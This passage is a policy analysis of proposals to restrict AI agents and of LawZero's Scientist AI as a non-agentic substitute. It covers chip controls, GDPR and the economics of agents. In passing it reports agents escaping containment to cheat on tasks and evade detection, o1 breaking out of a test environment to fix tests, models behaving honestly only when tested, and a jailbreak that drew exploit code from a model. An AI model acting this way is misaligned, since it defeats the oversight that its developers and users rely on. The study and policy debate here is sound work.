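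Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years. Drinkers turned to illegal suppliers, and when income tax receipts collapsed in the Depression, taxing legal alcohol became attractive again. The states ratified the repeal of Prohibition in December 1933.

The substitute-first claim is false if it means that no ban can pass without a substitute. It is more plausible as a claim about which bans last. A ban may not need a substitute if few people yet use what it prohibits. If many people use it every day, a ban can still pass in unusual circumstances, but without a substitute those people remain a large group with a reason to seek repeal.

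### Who can supply the substitute

A conditional restriction protects users from losing something important before they can replace it, as the inhaler exemption did, and spares the government the embarrassment of a deadline that nobody can meet. But existing manufacturers may profit from the condition going unmet. Americans bought about nine million new cars in 1965, roughly a tenth of them in California. At up to $50 a car, each year without exhaust controls there saved carmakers and their customers as much as $45 million, more than twice what the four outside partnerships had spent on development.

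Similarly, Lee and colleagues note that rules requiring the best available technology give firms little incentive to improve on it, because firms seldom earn anything from the research.

Outsiders can overcome this if they can reach the buyer. California's law let outsiders trigger the rule but left the carmakers to decide whose device to install. A chemical company that had watched four partnerships lose $20 million would think carefully before entering a similar contest. Los Angeles County's fleet purchases may have been a better incentive because they paid the company that acted first. A government can also promise to buy a set number of certified devices, or pay the inventor for the right to license the design to everyone. Either would have given the outsiders something for their work even after the carmakers produced cheaper systems.

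The other remedy is to start the restriction on a fixed date, whether or not a substitute is ready, and grant exemptions only for short periods. A company without a substitute then has to keep reapplying, and a rival that has one can object. The lead chromate maker in Europe was in this position. Such a rule is harder to pass than California's was, because users who will need exemptions can see from the start that they may not get them.

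## Proposed restrictions on AI agents and the state of non-agentic systems

A law that banned AI agents only once a substitute was ready would have to define both the systems it forbids and what counts as an acceptable substitute. Existing proposals differ considerably on which systems to forbid. The best-known candidate substitute, Scientist AI, is still at an early stage, and Bengio is now trying to turn it into an agent.

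### What the proposals would restrict

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much an AI model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model produces text and the program displays it. In a router, the next level, the model's answer decides which of two paths the program takes. Above that, the model chooses how to run a function, such as what to search for on the web. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, but it can use only functions that people have written. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

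Mitchell and her co-authors, who all worked at the AI company Hugging Face, oppose only the top level of autonomy. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level writes its own code and may get around that block in a way no developer foresaw. The researchers think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and how closely people are involved.

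It is unclear how much this would forbid. By the ranking alone, any system that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous, including ordinary coding agents. But the researchers also describe the systems they oppose as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so a company could argue that an agent confined to an isolated computer stays within its constraints. That argument is weaker than it was in 2025. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio reviewed the incidents of the previous few months and wrote that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had tried to avoid detection.

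*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) instead proposes stopping the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at levels that match or exceed the best humans. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He also proposes hard caps on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful.

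Aguirre would keep what he calls Tool AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he gives examples with only one of the three properties. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties would stay legal but need careful management. People would have to make the important decisions, and the developer of a system that acted by itself would have to state and justify the probability that it would exceed its limits. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would arrive later without more powerful AI, and considers this a real drawback.

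The table applies both proposals to some examples.

| System | Acceptable to Mitchell and colleagues? | Acceptable to Aguirre? |
|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding program | Yes | Yes |
| Expert-level system that answers any question but takes no action | Yes | Yes, with careful management |
| Expert-level general agent limited to functions that people wrote | Yes, with human control | No |
| Warehouse robot that writes and runs its own code | No | Yes, with careful management |

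Only Aguirre's proposal would stop a highly capable general agent regardless of the code it used. His caps on computing power could also affect the substitute, because they would apply to a very large non-agentic system.

Bengio has asked companies for a narrower restriction. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he urged them not to design the next generation of AI with AI systems they cannot trust. Unlike Aguirre's plan, this would not restrict customers' agents. It also depends on what the AI is doing, whereas the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is about how capable the AI is.

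### Small restrictions already in force

Some open-source software projects, which let outsiders propose changes to their code, already refuse autonomous agents. For *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli collected 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 83 per cent of the policies permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 15 per cent forbid it. They found 26 cases of projects refusing autonomous agents, including the Bitcoin software and the code editor Zed.

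Two thirds of the policies require a person to be closely involved, for example by testing the code and answering questions about it. An unattended agent could not meet this requirement, so the restriction on agents extends beyond those 26 cases. These projects restrict the AI's autonomy, in Feng and colleagues' sense, but not its abilities. A programmer may use a coding agent that the project would refuse if it worked unsupervised.

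Such a rule is easy to adopt because the substitute, an AI tool with a person in charge, is already available and requires nothing from the project. Many maintainers also have a more immediate worry than safety, which is that agents can produce plausible but worthless code faster than volunteers can review it.

Enforcing the rule is harder. Maintainers can close a suspicious contribution or ban its sender, but they can't always tell whether a person was involved. Those who run llama.cpp, a program for running language models, use their rules to tell any autonomous agent to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and obeys the rules. Not every project is becoming stricter. At least one replaced its ban on AI-generated contributions with instructions for coding agents.

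Governments have mostly regulated how people use AI, whether or not the system is an agent. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee and stop AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. In January 2026, Singapore published voluntary guidance specifically on agents, which recommends limiting what agents can access and having people approve important steps.

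### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Developers usually train a language model to continue human writing, then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose, since it imitates people who have goals and learns to please its raters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a system to explain its data instead. A world model would generate theories about what produced the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

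In July 2026, LawZero published a more detailed design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues). The paper begins with how the system should interpret text. If a company announces that its new drug relieves migraine, an ordinary language model learns to write similar announcements. Scientist AI would record as a fact only that the company made the claim, and would treat the claim itself as a statement that may be true or false.

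The system would then use all its data to estimate how likely the statement is to be true. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new drugs work, and that companies announce success for 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 30 per cent of those that don't. Companies would then announce success for 9 drugs that work and 27 that don't, so based on the announcement alone, the probability that a drug works is 9 in 36, or 25 per cent. If the system also has trial measurements that are four times as likely when a drug works as when it doesn't, the odds that it works rise from 1:3 to 4:3, which is a probability of about 57 per cent.

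Statisticians call the result a Bayesian posterior. No computer could calculate it exactly for every statement about the world, so a neural network called the Predictor would learn to approximate it. For harder questions, another trained model, the Explainer, would generate possible explanations, for example that the company had hidden a failed trial. The Predictor would estimate how likely each explanation was and combine them into an answer.

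The Predictor would get no reward for the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and his co-authors call consequence invariance. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and customers who read the forecast withdraw their money. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, the system could learn to make forecasts that cause bank failures. LawZero would instead train the Predictor on a fixed dataset collected beforehand. Developers could include the bank's collapse in the data for a later model, but they could not use it to choose between versions of the current one.

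The system still has to avoid giving answers that would help someone do harm. Separate code would therefore ask the Predictor how likely a specified harm H is if it releases an answer and if it withholds it. It would withhold the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, α is a threshold that people set, and logit p means ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the difference is about 1.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. This assumes that silence is safe, which may not be true if the question comes from a doctor in an emergency.

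The 2025 paper proposes three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more intelligent systems safely. A company that used it to check an agent would still have the agent, so a ban on agents would eliminate this use. The other two uses come closer to replacing agents, because a research laboratory might otherwise give the same work to an agent.

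### What the safety case establishes

The July 2026 paper contains a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Roughly, it shows that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. R is the largest share of dangerous systems among randomly generated Predictors with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

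Those figures are invented, and the researchers argue that R and C are small without measuring either. They say R is small because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together. If a dangerous plan needed 20 of them, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But errors in a neural network often share a cause. A system that misunderstood one toxin might wrongly reassure people in all 20 answers, so the true chance could be much higher.

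The case for a small C depends on consequence invariance. If training never rewards a system for its effects on the world, it doesn't directly favor harmful systems. It could still favor them by accident if whatever made a Predictor accurate also tended to make it dangerous. The researchers rely on this effect being limited. Their theorem is useful because it identifies what experiments would have to measure, but until someone measures it, the theorem is weak evidence that an actual system would be safe.

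One worry is that the system might have knowledge it does not reveal. Bengio and his co-authors reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words and that training penalises probabilities that contradict each other. They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, since a neural network could hold beliefs that it never expresses in language. But they argue that a hidden goal could do serious harm only by producing a pattern of false predictions.

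The argument also leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know. It covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse, or malicious questions meant to trick the system. It doesn't establish that the training data contain enough information to recognise every danger, and it doesn't cover several Predictors working together or an agent built with one. LawZero acknowledges most of these limits in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, and proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

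### A design without a finished prototype

As of late 2026, researchers know in principle how Scientist AI would work. They have listed what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but have not finished an algorithm for it. The experiments described on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models instead. In one study, researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read a sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The study is relevant to safety because a model that notices such disturbances might be able to tell when it is in training, but the study is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

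Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and had not settled on a product. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of operations, said that a completely new model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude would come "maybe at the end". In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as one that researchers were still building.

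Funding has been scarce until recently. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero had raised US$30 million by its launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million by August. The total was still about US$35 million when Bengio spoke to Wiblin in April 2026. Bengio hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government support, and said that a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions.

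The hundreds of millions came within five months, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September 2026, according to LawZero (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada. In July, NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components of the system. The government funding, a little over US$200 million, could pay for a serious prototype. It would cover about a tenth of a frontier-scale model if one costs US$2 billion, the low end of "billions".

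Language models that only answer questions, without tools or the ability to act, are a simpler kind of non-agentic system and are already produced at scale. They are at the lowest of Mitchell's levels, so a legislature that cared only about preventing AI from acting would already have a substitute. Bengio objects that such models may still have acquired goals in training and may mislead the people who rely on them. His alternative is meant to be safer but is not yet on the market.

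### The demand for agents

Customers have adopted agents without waiting for either kind of non-agentic system to improve. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can carry out a whole programming task, using other software and running the code they write. Hora and his co-authors cite estimates that by early 2026 coding agents were used in nearly 30 per cent of GitHub projects and 76 per cent of new ones. Programmers may use them only for small jobs, but they clearly want software that does more than answer questions.

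The companies that sell agents are also far richer than LawZero. OpenAI, which makes Codex, was valued at US$852 billion in March 2026, about 4,000 times the new government funding. That valuation covered everything OpenAI might earn, not just from agents, but the company can easily afford to improve its agents. Patriquin also cites a forecast that worldwide sales of products for managing AI's risks will grow by nearly 500 per cent to US$21 billion by 2035. That implies sales of roughly US$3.5 billion now, enough to support a decent business selling a guardrail. But the forecast comes from a market research firm and covers many products besides LawZero's.

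Bengio told Wiblin that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". He had presented Scientist AI mainly as a system without goals and thought he could have explained it better. After building the guardrail, he wants to use the same principles to build an agent.

A program can query the Predictor for the probability that each action would achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then take the action with the highest probability. In the earlier example of payment software with a security flaw, suppose that installing a fix immediately has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding safely, and that testing it on a copy first raises this to 95 per cent. The program would test first. It would query the Predictor again after each step, and the two together would be an agent.

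Very little code therefore separates the non-agentic system from an agent. An outright ban on agents would also ban the product Bengio now hopes to build. If a law exempted non-agentic systems, it would have to prevent customers from adding that code themselves. Aguirre's approach would treat the combined system like any other agent and stop it if it were general and capable enough.

Bengio believes the agent can have the same kind of safety guarantees as the Predictor, and said he could reuse much of the mathematics. The paper that followed in July excludes agents built on the Predictor, and LawZero calls them a subject of current research. For now, the agent's safety has less support than the Predictor's. The agent also has goals by design, so its safety would depend on the program running the right queries about harm every time the agent acts.

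### Doubts about feasibility and timing

Bengio suggested that Scientist AI could be more capable than current systems because it would learn what is true and not just what people say. Wiblin doubted this, since the leading companies would presumably be investing heavily in the approach if Bengio were right. Bengio answered that the companies did not yet understand the approach, because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to existing methods. The mathematics has been public since July, so the first explanation is now weaker, but the second remains plausible. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to an unproven method could fall behind its rivals. He thought a company already losing the race might have more reason to try it, and Bengio agreed this was plausible.

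Bengio also argues that the change is smaller than it sounds, because LawZero could keep most of the data and techniques that companies already use and change mainly the format of the data and what training rewards. That would make development cheaper. A difficult technical problem remains, because most writing consists of claims, and a system trained on it sees few statements that it can treat as established facts. LawZero would have the system estimate the truth of every claim it reads, and would include measurements and mathematical proofs in the data. The researchers acknowledge that they are assuming this will work on subjects where they have few direct observations, and that it needs testing.

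The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection. Scientists learn about causes by intervening in the world, for instance by giving a drug to some patients and not others. The post argues that a system that never acts can't reliably distinguish cause from coincidence, and that agents free to explore will always be ahead of it. One commenter replied that such a system could learn a lot from the fact that causes usually precede effects and from how people write about causes. The writer answered that this would make the system an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

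The objection is only partly convincing. A system can learn about causes from experiments people have already done, and medical journals contain thousands of them. Scientist AI could also suggest new experiments for people to run. But it would have to wait for the results, and LawZero's rules would allow information about the effects of its own answers to enter only a later round of training. An agent in an automated laboratory could run an experiment overnight and start the next one in the morning. The critic is probably right that the agent would learn faster in subjects where experiments are quick and cheap.

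The post also points out that a truthful answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe how to build an agent to find a cure. The guardrail is supposed to withhold such an answer if it detects the danger, but LawZero's safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

Wiblin also asked what would happen if Scientist AI arrived too late. Bengio replied that he could not guarantee success, but that even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction would justify trying, and that it would be foolish to rely entirely on patching current systems. This is a good argument for funding the research, but it gives a legislature little idea of when a substitute will be ready. Even the guardrail may take longer than its modest role suggests. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports Bengio as saying that it must be "at least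 as smart" as the agent it checks. If so, a guardrail that is good enough for the agents of 2026 may be inadequate for those on sale when LawZero finishes it.

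## Whether restricting agents would produce competitive non-agentic systems

Aguirre expects that limits on AI would improve the tools that remain legal. In *Keep the Future Human* he predicts that companies barred from building ever larger models would put their money into making smaller ones "better, more diverse, and more specialized", and that start-ups would probably have more room than they do now. The theory of directed technical change supports this inducement claim, since scientists who can no longer profit from one field move to another.

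Aguirre gives the prediction only a few sentences. For a restriction on agents to produce non-agentic systems that can compete, several things would have to be true:

1. Companies believe that the restriction will last.
2. Regulators can tell an agent from a non-agentic system.
3. Non-agentic systems can do most of what customers want from agents.
4. Somebody outside the leading AI companies can supply them.
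5. Customers can't easily turn them back into agents.
6. Developers don't move to a country without the restriction.

No government has restricted agents for long enough to test this argument directly. The closest thing to a test is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China.

### What the chip controls induced

The clearest evidence that export controls can induce innovation comes from a 2007 US rule that required licences for exporting certain civilian goods that China's military could also use. Officials had drafted a list of 77 products and then removed 18. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the 18 others. After the rule, the affected firms' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent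 relative to the comparison firms. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. Officials had chosen which goods to keep on the list mainly by their military value, so China may have been about to invest more in those goods anyway.

The controls on AI chips date mostly from October 2022. Before then, Nvidia, the leading American designer, had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market, according to its chief executive in the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia had 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 and its Chinese rival Huawei had 28 per cent. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent in a year to 678,000 chips, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Chinese companies therefore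 make AI chips at scale, but these chips are not yet competitive for the hardest work. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that developers still train the most advanced models mainly on Nvidia's chips.

The controls only partly explain China's shift towards domestic chips. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that China published plans to replace foreign chips in 2015, three years before the first of the recent American restrictions. The Chinese government has since put an estimated $150 billion into the effort. But CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that Chinese companies that needed the best chips had little reason to buy local ones until they feared losing access to foreign ones. Chinese research in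 general was also becoming more independent. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) found that the domestic share of the science behind Chinese patents rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, and passed the American share in 2021.

Chinese developers also learned to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after 2022 Chinese researchers shifted towards compressing models and running them cheaply. Around major American policy announcements, developers also made more copies of openly available language-model software to work on. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and 0.012 for American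 ones. Jin and colleagues present these as associations, and China was encouraging open software before the controls. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a RAND estimate that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to run as comparable American ones, and attributes this directly to the hardware limits. But every AI company wants to cut its running costs, so Chinese developers would probably have made some of this saving anyway.

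On balance the chip controls support the claim that bans induce substitutes, but they restricted an input to AI rather than a kind of AI. Chinese companies went on building the same kinds of systems, including agents, with more efficient methods. This is awkward for Aguirre, who also wants to cap the computing power that companies may use. If a shortage of chips makes developers more efficient, a cap would do the same, and regulators would have to keep lowering it to hold back the same capabilities.

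Losing a market can also discourage invention. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese applications for American patents fell by 9 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, relative to applications at other foreign patent offices. The paper suggests that Chinese companies had less reason to invent for American customers they could no longer reach.

### Whether companies would believe the restriction

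In June 2026 the American government showed that it could take a leading AI model off the market almost at once. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

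Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon bypassed the public model's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found they could do the same.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic announced no change to the underlying model. It promised officials earlier access to its future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,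 concluded that the market was effectively back where it had been before the government stepped in.

Eighteen days is far too short to develop a new kind of AI, so this episode can't refute the inducement claim. It does suggest that a company that thinks a restriction is negotiable will look for the smallest change that will get it lifted. An investor considering a non-agentic rival would have learned that the leading product can disappear overnight and return before the rival has time to hire staff.

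Companies seem to expect some kind of regulation. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and the three leading American developers have each published proposals for a federal law, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI, which campaigns for such a law, also says all three have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. Companies also have reason to expect legislators to retreat. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, though the measure did not become law.

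The chip controls were no more stable, as Washington eventually agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip in China. But by then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, which helped secure customers for Huawei and let it invest without believing that the American rule would last. A government that restricted agents could similarly promise to buy non-agentic systems for its own offices, whether or not the restriction lasted.

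### Measuring agency

Agency has no accepted unit of measurement, whereas car exhaust can be measured in grams per mile. Regulators could count the actions a system takes without approval, list the accounts and machines it can control, or measure the length of the tasks it can finish alone. METR, a research nonprofit, already estimates the length of tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. But the result depends on the software around the model. The same model might do nothing by itself in a chat window but complete a full day's work when connected to a code editor.

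Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* questions whether there is a clean line between tools and agents. A neural network can choose which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, or which examples to learn from next, all before it affects anything outside itself. Even a program that only suggests driving routes changes traffic when thousands of drivers follow it. These are good reasons to doubt that agency has a natural boundary, but a law doesn't need one. The limit on lead in paint, for example, was not a natural boundary. Legislators need a line that inspectors can check, such as a rule that no AI may change a bank's live software until a named employee approves the change.

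Tests of the model itself are harder to trust. Bengio told Wiblin that current systems are likely to detect when they are being tested, so an AI might act honest only during tests. A model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which recognised emissions tests because engineers wrote software to do so.

Regulators also lack an agreed scale for much narrower questions. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no common way to rate the severity of a "jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the method. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they might have settled the Amazon case without a ban.

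Because permissions are easiest to check where people use AI, legislators may prefer to regulate the companies that build AI into products, such as a hospital's software supplier, rather than the AI's developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could make AI less safe. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general AI system to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer still. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises with the safety of the final product.

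Suppose that revenue is four times the final safety level, that the two firms split it equally, and that each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each firm adds 1 unit of safety, because safety beyond that would cost it more than the revenue it brings, and the final level is 2. A rule that the specialist's product must reach 1.6 can make the product less safe, even though 1.6 is below the level the firms reach without the rule. The developer can now spend nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. The developer loses 0.8 in revenue but saves 1 in costs, so its profit rises.

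| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 2, specialist 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, both firms earn more than with no rule. Each gains from the other's spending on safety but won't spend enough by itself, and the rule commits them both to spending more. In the full model, the firms also bargain over how to split the revenue and can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues find that even then, a weak rule on specialists alone backfires in a wide range of cases.

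The model assumes that buyers will pay for safety, which is doubtful when an agent mostly endangers people other than its buyer. Still, the incentive it describes is realistic. If a law required only hospitals to keep their AI from acting on its own, a developer could keep training its AI systems to act autonomously and leave the hospitals' suppliers to restrain them.

### Work that needs answers and work that needs actions

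A good non-agentic system could serve customers who mainly want answers, such as a doctor who wants a second opinion on a scan but will still examine the patient, or a chemist who wants a list of promising molecules but will still test them. It would be less useful to customers who want the work done. If hackers attack a company overnight, the company needs something to disconnect the affected machines, and a report wouldn't help much if the attack continued before anyone read it.

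Branwen thinks most demand is of the second kind. He argues that people use a route planner because they want to arrive, and would rather not drive. Needing a person to carry out a system's advice also limits how much time the system can save. If an engineer needs eight hours to write a software fix and two hours to check and install it, a non-agentic system that wrote the fix instantly would make the job five times as fast. No further improvement in the system could make the job faster than that, but an agent that also checked and installed the fix might finish in minutes.

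Keeping a person involved may not improve the result. According to Branwen, strong players working with chess programs once chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of the human's mistakes. Chess is an unusually favourable case for the machine, however, because the program has complete information about the board. In a hospital, a nurse may know something that isn't in the records, such as that a patient has stopped taking a medicine.

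In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much an economy might lose by doing without agents. He simulated growth to 2045 in a "Tool World", where AI only makes people more productive, and an "Agent World", where it can replace them entirely. On average, the Agent World economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster and ended up about 3.6 times as large. A few extreme runs pull up those averages. The median gap was 2.6 points, which, if steady, would make the economy only about two thirds larger after twenty years.

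Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and calls his result an upper bound. His model also builds in part of the gap, because it makes growth depend on population only in the Tool World. His figures are therefore better evidence of the losses governments may fear than of the likely size of those losses.

Banning agents would make it much easier for non-agentic systems to compete, because they would only have to be better than employees working with older software, rather than better than agents. Companies could therefore make money from non-agentic systems that nobody would choose today. But customers would remember what agents could do, and the larger the gap between agents and their substitutes, the harder they would lobby for repeal.

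### Who would supply the substitute

Huawei and the catalyst makers of the 1970s were outsiders that gained from rules restricting others. LawZero, which has yet to build Scientist AI, would be in a similar position if governments restricted agents. But the companies that sell agents also make the best systems for answering questions. If a law banned only autonomous action, they could comply within days by switching off their models' access to other software.

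If agents were restricted, the companies that make them could themselves supply the cheapest acceptable substitute, as happened in California in the 1960s. That would spread an existing product without leading to a new one. The companies would have a reason to develop something like Scientist AI only if the law also required evidence that a model had no hidden goals.

Data-protection law gives another reason to doubt that a restriction would help start-ups. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. It created a market for software that manages users' consent and made privacy-preserving methods more valuable. One such method is federated learning, which trains a model on people's phones without collecting their data centrally. But researchers at Google published it in 2016, two years before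 the law applied. They may have been anticipating the law, since the European Commission had proposed it in 2012, or they may simply have wanted to use data that people would not hand over.

The evidence that GDPR reduced the number of products is stronger. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have been abusing people's data, which the law was meant to stop. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that in the week after GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and the market among those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over many more customers than start-ups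 can. A restriction on agents would have the same effect if every developer had to prove that its system was not an agent.

### Keeping a tool from becoming an agent

A few lines of code can turn a predictor such as Scientist AI into an agent, and the predictor might recommend this itself. The blog post *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a powerful tool for the most effective plan within the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

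Developers may also create agency without meaning to. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

Branwen adds that agents should be better even at answering questions, because they can run experiments, choose what to read next, and stop early when the answer is clear. An agent can also behave like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. This holds if the agent learns when not to act, but it doesn't establish how much better the agent would be. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, with no freedom to explore. But developers have since improved them a great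 deal by rewarding them for completing tasks, which supports Branwen's view.

These arguments show that companies and customers would be tempted to turn tools into agents, but a law can make that harder. American drivers in the 1970s could remove a catalytic converter or ruin it with leaded petrol, and some did, but most left it alone. A company that runs a non-agentic model on its own computers can look for customers who keep asking it what to do next, and close their accounts. It can't do this once it has published the model for anyone to download. Aguirre accepts that governments would need strong restrictions on releasing powerful systems publicly. Such restrictions would go against the trend Jin and colleagues found in China, where restrictions on chips accompanied a move towards open models.

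### Production abroad

The chip controls also show how quickly trade can get around one country's restriction. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) examined monthly exports from 2017 to August 2024. American exports of the controlled chips to China fell by 21 per cent, but exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66 per cent, or about $11 billion a year. The European Union's rose by 139 per cent and Japan's by 65 per cent, even though some American rules also apply to foreign companies that use American technology.

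AI is easier to move than chipmaking equipment. Users in a restricted country can already rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out. A company in a country that banned agents could rent one from abroad in the same way, and its government might not notice.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries lose less by regulating than they fear. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safety rules would not last. The paper also credits environmental standards with giving the car industry Tesla and BYD, but this overstates the standards' role, because both companies owed much to the market for phone and laptop batteries. The rapid spread of AI also weakens the case for restricting agents in one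 country. If foreign developers are only months behind, customers will soon be able to buy abroad the agents they have lost at home.

A large market can still influence foreign producers by controlling what they may sell there. Several countries together would have more influence, and Bengio told Wiblin he would like a treaty, which might start with a group of democracies. Members would agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate other countries, and to share the benefits. The Montreal Protocol kept its members partly by restricting trade with outsiders. An AI treaty would need much larger penalties if governments believed an estimate close to Sytsma's, because a country that expected to grow 3.8 points faster by leaving would accept a large loss of trade.

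### Rewards in place of mandates

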